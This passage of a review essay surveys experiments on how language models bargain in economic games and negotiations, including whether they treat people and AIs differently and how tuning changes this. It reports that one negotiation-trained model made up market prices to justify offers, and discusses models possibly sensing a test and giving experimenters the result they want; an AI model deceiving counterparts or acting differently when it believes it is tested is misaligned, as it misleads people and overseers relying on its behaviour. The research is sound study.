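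The study still makes the strategic account of the ultimatum game more plausible. GPT-5 mini guesses 22 against people and 0 against AIs. Araujo and Uhlig also tested it in the ultimatum game, where it offers people more than AIs, as one would expect of a player that considers machines more rational. The direction fits good strategy, but its offers to people are still low enough to risk refusal. Skill at guessing games is also different from willingness to refuse an insulting offer, and Kim's models did not predict that willingness.

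### Accurate forecasts and poor bargains

A model may know what the other side wants and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen3 model negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Skilled negotiators would use this list to concede terms that matter to the other side but not to them, in return for terms they want.

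Sellers did not score higher when they had the buyer's list. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract, their average score went from 0.446 when neither side had a list to 0.402 when they had the buyer's, while the buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss is within the range of chance, but the buyer's gain is not. The share of talks that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%. Buyers who had the seller's list gained almost nothing from it.

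To check whether the models had overlooked the list, Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract from the written reasoning what each side thought the other wanted. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time. The answers were in the prompt, so this tested reading more than inference, though it rules out oversight as the explanation. However, when a model moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually secured no gain on its own priorities in the same offer. The opening price predicted the final price far better than either side's actual interest in the price did. Requiring a model to state a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the deals more efficient, and it reduced the number of deals between informed parties.

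These sellers conceded to another copy of the same model, with no human involved. In an experiment that used only human counterparts, the same concessions would look like softness towards humans. Experimenters therefore have to compare a model's offer with the best reply to its forecast of what the counterpart will do.

It is less certain how far the result applies to the ultimatum game, because a proposer there names one number, whereas selling a car means planning trades across ten terms and many turns. Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 in a much simpler hide-and-seek game. When they gave it the opponent's actual belief about its next move, its choices matched the best reply in 96.3% of cases, up from 66.7%, though over only 54 decisions. Having the model write out the opponent's belief itself did not reliably improve its forecasts. A recent model can apparently act on a forecast in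 a one-step game but has more trouble forming one from what the opponent has done.

In longer negotiations, there is more reason to doubt that a model's concessions are calculated. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four leading language models, including in six scenarios that gave one side more power. The people adapted to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the range where agreement was possible and held to fixed targets whatever their leverage. If a model made different offers to people and to AIs for strategic reasons, the gap should shrink or grow with how much the model stood to lose from a refusal. Models this rigid would be unlikely to adjust their offers that way.

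### When friendliness pays

Good strategy may call for warmth towards machines too. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a tournament in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). The 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations about a chair, a table, a flat and a job. The team scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness), then examined how the scores related to the results.

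Warm agents earned more because they reached more deals, even though all their counterparts were AIs. When they did reach a deal in the rental and job talks, their warmth earned them fewer points than cold agents got. Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal, but they also reached an impasse more often. This is the same tradeoff as in the best-offer calculation, with the chance of a deal replacing the chance of acceptance. As an invented example, an agent that wins 60% of the available gain in half its talks averages 30%, while one that wins 50% in seven talks out of ten averages 35%.

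Agents were sometimes explicitly told to build rapport for their own gain. The press release for the journal article (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions were to put rapport above everything else and then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well for itself and left a good impression on its counterparts. "The Art of the Deal", an agent told to be ruthless, did poorly because other agents kept walking away.

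Participants chose their own instructions, so those who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The tournament used only one model, and the penalty for coldness depends on how readily that model walks away from a rude counterpart, which its training may have shaped. Each negotiation was also a single encounter. All of them were between AIs, so the data cannot show whether warmth works better with people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing this by randomly assigning negotiators to human or AI counterparts.

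Even so, the result undercuts the common inference that a model that is pleasant to people is giving up money for their sake. A selfish model would be pleasant to machines too if it expected them to end a negotiation over rudeness. A model can also be friendly without offering generous terms, and a study that scores only tone will miss this.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. But people in ultimatum games refuse low offers even though their only alternative is to get nothing.

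## Different treatment of people where the model has nothing to gain

Strategy can explain why a model offers more to a person than to another AI only if the person can still respond to the offer. If the recipient can't refuse, repay or walk away, a selfish model has no reason to give anything, and its forecasts of what people will accept no longer matter. If the model still treats people and AIs differently under those conditions, the difference must have another source. The dictator game and the last move of a one-shot trust game meet these conditions, and a conversation with nothing at stake comes close.

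### Dictator games

People may give money in the dictator game out of altruism, fairness norms or concern for their self-image, according to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). A language model's gift may also be a stock answer. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues gave eight models the game in ten neutral wordings, ten times each, and the models usually split the money evenly. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-analysis the paper cites. A model that answers "half" every time shows no gap between what it gives people and what it gives AIs, either because it regards them equally or because it ignores the recipient.

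When models did depart from an even split, small changes in wording were sometimes the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt wrote the currency as "BTC" than when it wrote "Bitcoin". Some long system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) also made several models more generous. A difference between how a model treats "a person" and "an AI" in a single wording therefore means little unless it is larger than the differences produced by irrelevant rewording. Einwiller and colleagues measured the effects of rewording but did not vary the recipient, so their results don't show whether models treat people and AIs differently.

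In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) varied whom a model could share with, testing four OpenAI models in December 2022. In the prompt, they offered to buy between 10 and 1,000 tokens, the units in which OpenAI bills for text, to use the model's services. The model could keep the whole purchase or share part of it with one of the other three models, the human experimenter or a charity.

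Only text-davinci-003, the most capable of the four models, typically gave away more than about 1%. Its median gift was 32–36% to the other models, 22% to the experimenter and 24% to the charity. This made the human–AI gap −10 to −13 points. With nearly a thousand trials per recipient, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate task that involved nobody else, the model took the largest available payoff 92% of the time, so its gifts were probably not arbitrary.

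Johnson and Obradovich tentatively compare this pattern to favouring one's kin, but the model may instead have been reluctant to turn tokens into money, whoever received it. In their prompts, the human recipient was the experimenter, who had written the prompt and paid for the tokens, so a gift to him was a cash refund, while a gift to another model kept the tokens in use. The charity would also have received cash, and its share was almost the same as the experimenter's.

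### The first and last moves of a trust game

A transfer in the trust game may be an investment. A sender who starts with $10, sends *s* and expects the receiver to return a fraction *r* of the tripled amount expects to finish with

$$10 - s + 3rs$$

so sending pays whenever *r* is above one third. A selfish sender who expects people to return 40% and AIs 30% will send a person all $10, for an expected $12. It will send an AI nothing, because $10 sent would bring back only $9. The first move can therefore produce the largest possible gap in people's favour from a sender with no regard for them.

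An early study of models, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has this limitation. Most of the models it tested sent more to a receiver described as human than to one described as an AI agent. Vicuna-33b, an open model from 2023, sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to an agent than when the prompt did not identify the receiver, a gap of $1.24 on a $10 stake. The researchers conclude that models place more trust in humans. That is a claim about what the models expect from the receiver, and the first move can't support a stronger claim.

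Each model in this experiment was also playing a series of invented people, 53 in all, with a name, a job and a background. The gap may show how a model predicts a particular analyst or teacher would treat a machine, which could differ from how the model acts as itself.

Xie, Chen and colleagues ran both a trust game and a dictator version, in which the experimenter still triples the transfer but the receiver can return nothing. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator version, whereas people in an earlier study sent $6.00 and $3.60. Hope of repayment thus accounts for little of what GPT-4 sent, and any difference between what it sends to humans and to AIs might also be mostly non-strategic. But the researchers compared human and AI receivers only in the trust game, so this is a guess that the dictator version could have tested.

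In another of their games, GPT-4's characters could take a fixed sum or a risk with a 46% chance of success. When success depended on another player's choice, 72% took the risk, but only 21% did so when it was a plain gamble. The odds were identical, so they can't explain the difference. However, the game compares a player with a lottery, and trusting the player may also benefit somebody, while the gamble involves nobody else. A version with a human player and an AI player at the same stated odds would directly measure any difference in how the model treats them.

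The receiver's decision in a one-shot game doesn't have this problem. The amounts models return vary widely with the role they are told to play. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Claude, ChatGPT-4 and Bard returned 0–17% when told to be selfish and 37–50% when told to be unselfish.

An experimenter would measure a human–AI gap here by giving the model the same transfer from a "person" and from an "AI" and comparing how much it returns. The model might return more to the person without having greater regard for people, because returning money is partly repaying a favour. It might treat $10 from a person as an act of trust and $10 from an AI as the output of a calculation.

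### Dividing points between others

Experimenters can also remove self-interest by giving the model no share. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each agent belonged to an arbitrary group and divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 treated the two alike, and lower numbers favoured the first recipient at the second's expense. When the recipients came from different groups, the member of the agent's own group was always the first recipient.

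In the all-agent version, the average choice between a group member and an outsider ranged from 2.8 to 4.7, depending on the payoff table. The average was close to 7 when both recipients belonged to the same group, so the agents clearly favoured their own side. This favouritism disappeared when the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human, with averages between 6.7 and 7.0. In the payoff table where each point gained by one recipient is usually a point lost by the other, the outsider's share rose from about 9 points to nearly 12.

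When Wang and colleagues planted text denying that any real humans were taking part, the agents again favoured their own group over people. Wang and colleagues infer that the models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans that they apply only when they believe a human is present.

The first half of that inference is weaker than the second. The agents' choices clearly changed with how the text described the other side. But the published prompts describe the agents as boarding-school students and the recipients as students too, without calling anyone an AI. The experiment therefore compares "human" with an ordinary member of another group, and the human label may have made the group rivalry less relevant. Wang and colleagues also wrote a question asking agents how likely it is that a real person is taking part. They do not report whether agents that gave higher answers treated people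 better, which would have tested the role of belief more directly.

Some self-interest also remained, because the prompt told each agent that its own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. The allocations were anonymous, so no agent could expect a personal reward for a favour, but a model might still reason that its group does well when members support each other.

A bigger concern is that these agents gave up nothing by showing favouritism. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested arbitrary group labels on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In one version, the model split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear label effect, the median advantage for the group member fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the model could keep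 points. For GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, the advantage fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

Chen explains that a split in which the model has nothing to gain or lose "invites the model to act out its group membership". Deleting the sentence that told the model it would receive nothing either way reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits by GPT-4.1 mini from more than half to a quarter. The group labels had almost no effect on three current models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, in either version. Chen's labels were names such as Blue and Gold, so these results do not measure a human–AI gap, but whether the model has something to gain or lose could easily affect such a gap too.

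The designs can be compared by how much the model must give up for the other side to receive one more dollar, or one more point:

| Setting | Cost to the model |
|---|---|
| Dictator game, or last move of a one-shot trust game | 1 |
| Dictator game with the transfer tripled | 0.33 |
| Splitting points between two others | 0 |
| Politeness in conversation | 0 |

If a model favors people only when it loses nothing by doing so, that is weak evidence of how it will negotiate, because a concession in a negotiation costs the model or its principal money. The dictator game is a better guide because the model loses every dollar it gives away.

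### Conversation without a payoff

A model has nothing at stake in a conversation, but conversation can show whether labelling its partner human or AI changes its manner. *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* reports 2,000 simulated conversations in which 50 GPT-3.5 "participants" talked to partners labelled human or AI. The partners were all identical models, so at the start they differed only in their label.

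With "human" partners, GPT-3.5 asked more questions, was more polite and used more language about thoughts and feelings. With "AI" partners, it wrote more words and expressed more positive sentiment, so neither style was clearly softer.

Some of the difference may have built up during the exchange. A partner will answer a question and tends to reply politely to a polite opening, so a small effect of the label on the first message could grow over later turns. Comparing only the first messages would exclude this buildup.

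The pattern also differs from that of human participants in a companion study, where only the use of "like" as a discourse marker shifted in a similar way. This is some evidence that GPT-3.5 was not just copying how people talk to machines, since copying should have made the two sets of results closer. But a model learns from what people have written, including fiction about robots, which may differ greatly from how people behave in a laboratory.

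### Where a remaining gap could come from

Training a model on text about people can change how it treats them, even if no one rates its answers. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on collections of invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. The collections covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives. In one, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another, they mostly used it to exploit others.

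The copies then played the sender in a trust game. The copies trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person who had returned little in ten past exchanges. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, although the money still went to another participant. The difference therefore came from whether a person controlled the outcome.

Expected repayment did not always explain the differences. After ten generous exchanges with someone described as a user of AI assistants, the copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 and those trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, though both groups expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. In the dictator game, where repayment was impossible, the copies trained on helpful users also gave more on average to someone described this way, but the other group's results varied widely between training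 runs.

The changes in belief appeared even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. But a second open model, OLMo, only partly reproduced the behaviour, and these documents emphasize a single message much more than ordinary writing does. Kumar and colleagues show that text can create a difference in how models treat people, but not that it created the gaps in the assistants that other researchers tested, or that ordinary text would favour people over AIs.

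The label may also reveal what the experiment is testing, since the prompt emphasizes that the other player is human. People in laboratory studies sometimes work out the purpose and behave accordingly. A model might similarly infer that the experimenter is testing for kindness to people, and act kindly for that reason.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) offers some indirect evidence, from a game that never mentioned a human opponent. Pairs of models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each contributed point therefore left the contributor 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other, it identified the opponent by the model's own name,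 which was false because the opponent was a different model.

The name given to the other player changed contributions by up to 4 points out of 10, and the direction depended on the instructions. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less on average if told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3 points more. A fixed preference for its own kind would not explain this reversal. Self-interest can't be ruled out either, since a player may expect a copy of itself to match its contributions. The results still show that identity labels other than "human" can affect behaviour as much as many reported human–AI gaps.

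In this first experiment, the prompt repeated the rules and the opponent's identity every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repetition. In one game, it counted seven reminders and noted their "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". Such remarks appeared in only 41 of some 18,000 rounds, but a model can react to a cue without writing about it. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons. GPT-4o's differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more. Long and Teplica suspect that the reminders had made the models more cautious, but they made all three changes at once, so they can't isolate the cause.

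To test for this, experimenters could mention whether the counterpart is a person or an AI among several incidental details, such as a home town and a favourite sport, and check whether the gap shrinks. They could also ask a separate copy of the model what it thinks the study is about. The strongest check would be to tell some copies that the researchers expect generosity to people and others that they expect generosity to AIs. If the gap follows the stated expectation, the model is trying to satisfy the experimenter, and its offers are weak evidence of how it regards people.

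Such compliance could itself come from tuning, because training on human approval may strengthen sycophancy, and a sycophantic model would be unusually willing to give researchers the result they seem to want. Human-feedback training could then lead a model to treat humans and AIs differently in the laboratory without making it any softer on people in a real negotiation. Even a comparison with the base model would not show whether the tuned model had learned regard for people or had only learned to please experimenters.

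## Comparing models before and after tuning

A tuned model that offers people more than it offers AIs could have picked up the habit at any stage, including the first, when it was only learning to predict text. To attribute the gap to tuning, an experimenter must also measure the base model's gap and subtract it. Let *T* be the tuned model's offer and *B* the base model's, with H for a counterpart labelled a person and A for one labelled an AI. Then

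$$\text{training effect on the gap} = (T_H - T_A) - (B_H - B_A)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two models offer these percentages of the sum:

| | Offer to a person | Offer to an AI | Human–AI gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Tuned model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Change | +15 | +10 | +5 |

Tuning raised offers to people by 15 points and offers to AIs by 10, so only 5 points of the increase are specific to people. An experimenter who tested only the tuned model would find that it offered people 10 points more than AIs and might attribute the whole gap to training, although half of it was already present in the base model. If the experimenter compared both models but only with human counterparts, they would find a 15-point increase and might mistake all of it for favoritism toward people, although offers to AIs also rose.

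The four offers are worth reporting separately because different changes can produce the same training effect. If tuning had left the offer to people at 45 and cut the offer to AIs from 40 to 35, the effect would again be 5 points, even though neither offer had increased.

A training effect of 5 points is also hard to detect. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 2 points, the effect has a standard error of 4, so it could easily be chance. Repeating the same prompt would help little, so the experimenter needs to use many wordings and give each one to both models.

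Percentage points can mislead too. In the earlier example of an impartial reward, the formula would give a training effect of about 12 points, even though the reward did not distinguish people from AIs. Comparing odds avoids this problem. In that example, the odds of generosity to people are about 2.1 times the odds of generosity to AIs both before and after training.

No published experiment appears to have measured all four offers. The experiments that vary the counterpart label use tuned models, and the studies that compare base and tuned models do not vary the label. The evidence on whether training causes the gap is therefore indirect.

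### Why base models are hard to test

A base model that is given the rules of the ultimatum game and asked for an offer may continue with more rules or another player's reply instead of making one. To avoid this, Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt partway through a structured answer, just after an open field labelled "decision". They then read off the probability that the model assigned to each permitted next word, such as "accept" or "reject", so the model never had to write anything. When the prompts had looser endings, the total probability that base models assigned to the permitted words fell from around 90% to below 10%.

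The same method would work for a responder in the ultimatum game. An experimenter could show both models an offer of 20% from "a person" and then from "an AI", and compare the probabilities of acceptance. Testing a proposer is harder because it can offer many different amounts, though limiting it to a short list would help. Worked examples in the prompt would also teach a base model the format, but it may copy the amounts in them. If the examples all show even splits, both models may offer half to everyone, in which case any gap will disappear.

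Prompt format also complicates the comparison, because developers tune assistants on text wrapped in a chat template, whereas base models learn from plain text. If each model gets the format it was trained on, the models differ in both training and prompt, and the template itself may affect how a model negotiates. Researchers can address this by running both models in both formats and checking that the result holds in each.

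Subtracting the base model's gap from the tuned model's also doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of the tuning. Suppose the gap is 5 points in the base model, 9 after supervised training and 10 after RLHF. Tuning has doubled the gap, but RLHF added only one of the five extra points. Measuring RLHF's share requires the checkpoint saved just before RLHF, which most developers don't release. The Allen Institute for AI did release the checkpoints between the training steps of Tülu 3.

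Better prompts can't make base and tuned models fully comparable, because their offers don't mean quite the same thing. When a prompt tells a base model that it is playing against a person, the model predicts how such a document would continue, so its 45% offer is a guess at what the player in that document would offer. The tuned model answers as an assistant with a fairly stable character. Part of any difference between their offers therefore comes from a change in whose behaviour the model produces. Recent base models may also have learned from chatbot conversations published on the web, so the "before" measurement may already include some effects of earlier tuning.

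### Predicting people's choices

The largest comparison of base and tuned models in bargaining tests how well they predict people's decisions. Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 pairs from 23 model families, each with a base model and the tuned version from the same organisation. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In 1,788 of these decisions, people accepted or rejected a division of money. Another 1,182 came from price haggling, and 3,180 came from a game in which a seller who knows a product's quality, and may lie about it, tries to persuade a buyer. The remaining 3,900 came from two repeated games with two possible moves. The people played against language models but did not know this for certain.

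For each decision, a model received the rules and the history of play and assigned a probability to the person's next move. Shapira and colleagues then calculated how closely each model's probabilities correlated with what people did, and recorded which model in each pair did better. They also ran the test on games played only once and on choices between lotteries.

| Human decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the tuned model predicted better |
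|---|---|---|
| Dividing money over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Price haggling | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated games with two moves | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two moves | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons (91%) in the games with several rounds. Prompt format accounts for a small part of this advantage. Each model received its usual format in the main comparison, but base models still won about 83% of comparisons when both models received plain text and about 84% when both received the tuned model's chat template. Rewording the task also made little difference. Base models won about 95% of comparisons across ten versions of the bargaining and haggling prompts, including versions that gave the model a selfish or fair-minded role.

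The tuned models predicted more accurately when there was no history to consider. They did better in all twelve types of one-shot game tested. In the longer games, they also won more of the first-round comparisons, but their lead was clearly larger than chance would produce only in the division of money (61 to 32). From the second round on, the base models won those comparisons by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning biases a model towards how people are supposed to behave. This bias helps it predict simple choices, but not the retaliation and returned favours that build up over repeated play.

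Shapira and colleagues excluded 245 of the 480 possible comparisons in the longer games because either a model put too little probability on the permitted words or neither model in the pair predicted people well. The base models' advantage held at every other cut-off they tried. But 97 of the remaining 235 comparisons involve Qwen models, which share much of their training, so the significance tests overstate the number of independent cases.

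Correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions, which is a bigger limitation for the question of generosity. Suppose people accept three kinds of offer 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a model predicts 50%, 65% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, although the model predicts that people are much more accommodating than they are. We therefore can't tell from the counts whether tuned models predict that people will accept offers more or less often than base models do.

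How well the two models predict people also doesn't show how either would play. A ruthless bargainer can still be an excellent judge of how often other people are kind. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a model playing exactly as game theory prescribes would be bad at predicting people.

Predictions still affect the gap, because a proposer's best offer depends on the chance of refusal. If tuning changes a model's predictions of how people will respond, it can change the strategic part of the gap without changing how much weight the model gives to other people's interests. The results suggest that tuning should, if anything, improve these predictions in the ultimatum game, which has a single round. But in a long haggle over a used car, a tuned model might fail to predict that a person will get annoyed and walk away. Both possibilities are untested, since nobody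 has compared the offers of these 120 pairs.

### Cooperation in a base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, searched the internals of a base model and its tuned version for a tendency closer to generosity. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

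A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B) and gives its answer after the last. The logit lens converts the model's internal state after an earlier layer into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. When a model plays the prisoner's dilemma, the logit lens shows its probability of cooperating changing from layer to layer.

In the tuned model, defection was more likely than cooperation through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose sharply to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% in the final layer. In the base model, the probability of cooperation passed 60% before the halfway point, reached about 99% and stayed high to the end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency comes from the original training on text and that tuning restrains it. They suggest that the model absorbed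 the tendency from human writing, but present this as an interpretation rather than a result.

If they are right, tuning made this model negotiate harder, contrary to the suspicion that it makes models soft. The result would also fit the findings on one-shot games in the study by Shapira and colleagues, where tuned models' predictions were closer to game-theoretic equilibrium than base models' predictions.

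The evidence is thin, however, because the base model never played the game. Its cooperation is inferred from one internal measurement, which can be a poor guide to play. In the tuned Llama 3 70B, the final layer favoured cooperation by 82%, but when that model reasoned step by step in a game against a copy of itself, it defected in practically every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe this as full cooperation that matches the internal measurement, but their results show almost no distance between the model's play and mutual defection.

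The prompt told the model to be rational and maximise its own payoff. Tuned models follow instructions better than base models do, so the tuned model's lower probability of cooperation may only show that it was following the prompt. Without that instruction, the tuned model might be more likely to cooperate than the base model. The prompt also listed "Cooperate" before "Defect", so the base model may partly have been favouring the first option. In later tests with neutral labels, the order of the labels affected how the tuned model's probabilities developed across layers.

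Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only one base model with its tuned counterpart, using an earlier version of the experiment whose randomly generated prompts could not be reproduced exactly. The tuned model's peak was about 80% in that version, compared with the 95% found later. They report that the contrast with the base model does not depend on this change, but they did not rerun the base model.

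The experimenters' tests of wording give stronger evidence. Three larger tuned models, Llama 3 70B and two Qwen2.5 models, were told to maximise their own payoff, but they cooperated in every round against copies of themselves when they answered without reasoning first. Cooperation fell to between 36% and 52% when the experimenters renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square" and described the game in neutral terms. Changing only the description had left it at 100%, so the fall came from the names. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral labels, the three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

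The word "Cooperate" evidently caused much of the effect, and "person" could have a similar influence in a bargaining prompt. If so, a tuned model might offer more whenever the word appears, yet treat a counterpart called "Maria, a teacher" no better than one with the name of an AI product. To test this, an experiment on the training effect would need several descriptions of each kind of counterpart. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos always called the other player "the opponent", so their results don't measure a human–AI gap for either model.

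The larger models also soon stopped cooperating when paired with the tuned Llama 3 8B, which defected almost every time. A model that cooperates fully with copies of itself can therefore bargain hard against a counterpart that takes advantage of it, and a test with only cooperative counterparts would not show this.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

If preference training encourages concession, later training with other goals might reduce it. Reasoning models are good candidates for testing this because developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers, where pleasing a reader isn't rewarded.

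*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with ordinary assistants in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds together. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into the pot. The pot grew by 60%, as in Long and Teplica's version, but here seven players shared it, so each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

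In each round, players also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted any player who contributed 5 tokens or fewer as a free rider.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
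| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All four ordinary assistants contributed more than any of the reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series). To justify its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. But copies of o1-mini averaged about 40 tokens a round, the amount everyone earns when nobody contributes, while copies of GPT-4o averaged 48.

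The experiment shows that an assistant-trained model need not be generous, but it doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, because the reasoning models also differ from the ordinary ones in size, data and much else. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would have made a closer comparison, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested only V3. The three o3-mini results come closer to isolating reasoning, since they differ only in how much the model reasons before answering. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, but this trend is uncertain because the high-effort figure, like the one for o1-preview, comes from a single run.

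Reasoning models can also have had preference training. DeepSeek R1 went through both reasoning training and preference training, so its behaviour reflects a mixture of the two. And since every group consisted of copies of one model, with no mention of people, the models might free ride on everyone, or they might contribute nothing to a group of unknown players but still give money to a person.

### Training on the bargain itself

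The most direct way to remove concession is to reward a model for getting a good deal. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, did this with SocialRL, a training method that they applied to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in six kinds of negotiation. One used items from Craigslist, a site for second-hand goods. The buyer there has a private target price, and its reward is

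$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{listing price} - \text{agreed price}}{\text{listing price} - \text{target price}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a listing at \$275 and a target of \$209, a deal at \$275 earns 0, one at \$242 earns 0.5, and one at or below \$209 earns 1. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the seller, or anyone else, liked the conversation.

Before training, the model opened at \$209 in such a negotiation and ended up paying the full \$275. Afterwards, it opened at \$150, went up to \$165, refused \$250 and settled at \$190. Its average reward in Craigslist negotiations rose from 0.32 to 0.58, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.54. The training had two steps, supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning, and they changed different habits:

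| Craigslist buyer | Before training | After supervised examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings below its own target price | 3% | 71% | 78% |
| Messages with firm commitments ("final offer") | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Polite messages | 53% | 15% | 51% |

The model learned to bid low mostly from the examples, and it learned to hold its position from the reward. Hua and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the second change, though the rise is large on either one. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 13.3% for what appears to be the same measure of firm commitments after reinforcement learning.

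The trained model was about as polite as the original, but it paid much less. The original model stated its own target price in more than half of its messages, and supervised training cut this to 1%. Some of the trained model's tougher bargaining was dishonest, because it had no information about comparable items and sometimes made up market prices to justify its offers.

Supervised training sometimes made the model concede more. In CaSiNo, a game about dividing camping supplies, the share of games in which the model conceded too much rose from 17% to 29% after training on supervised examples. With reinforcement learning, the share was below 14%. Different training steps can push concession in opposite directions, which is not visible when comparing only the starting and finished models. The same could be true of ordinary assistant training.

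Hua and colleagues attribute the original model's weakness to training for helpfulness and agreeableness. Their experiment can't test that, because their "base" model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is already a tuned assistant. A readiness to concede could have come from preference training, supervised examples or the pretraining text, and the SocialRL reward would act against it in the same way whichever the source.

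The results are relevant to the RLHF explanation, which requires training in one setting to change behaviour in another. Training on Craigslist negotiations raised the model's reward in another price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49. But training it to schedule meetings in its user's interest lowered its Craigslist reward from 0.32 to 0.17. Bargaining habits carried over well between similar tasks, but poorly or even harmfully between different ones. RLHF covers a far wider range of prompts than any of these training runs, so its effects may spread further, but the behaviour that raters reward in essays and brainstorming won't necessarily reappear in a negotiation over money.

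Rewarding a model for its payoffs doesn't always make it concede less, either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to haggle over the price of an item. Each side had a private reservation price, and in some negotiations no price would have benefited both sides. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek R1, then were trained with reinforcement learning while negotiating against GPT-4.1.

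Imitation roughly doubled the share of the available gain that the models won in completed deals. Playing the buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 22% to 41%. But the tougher models often failed to reach a deal. When the 14-billion-parameter model was the seller, its agreement rate in negotiations where a good deal was possible fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then undid both changes. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell back to 20%, and the larger one closed 99% of its possible deals as a seller.

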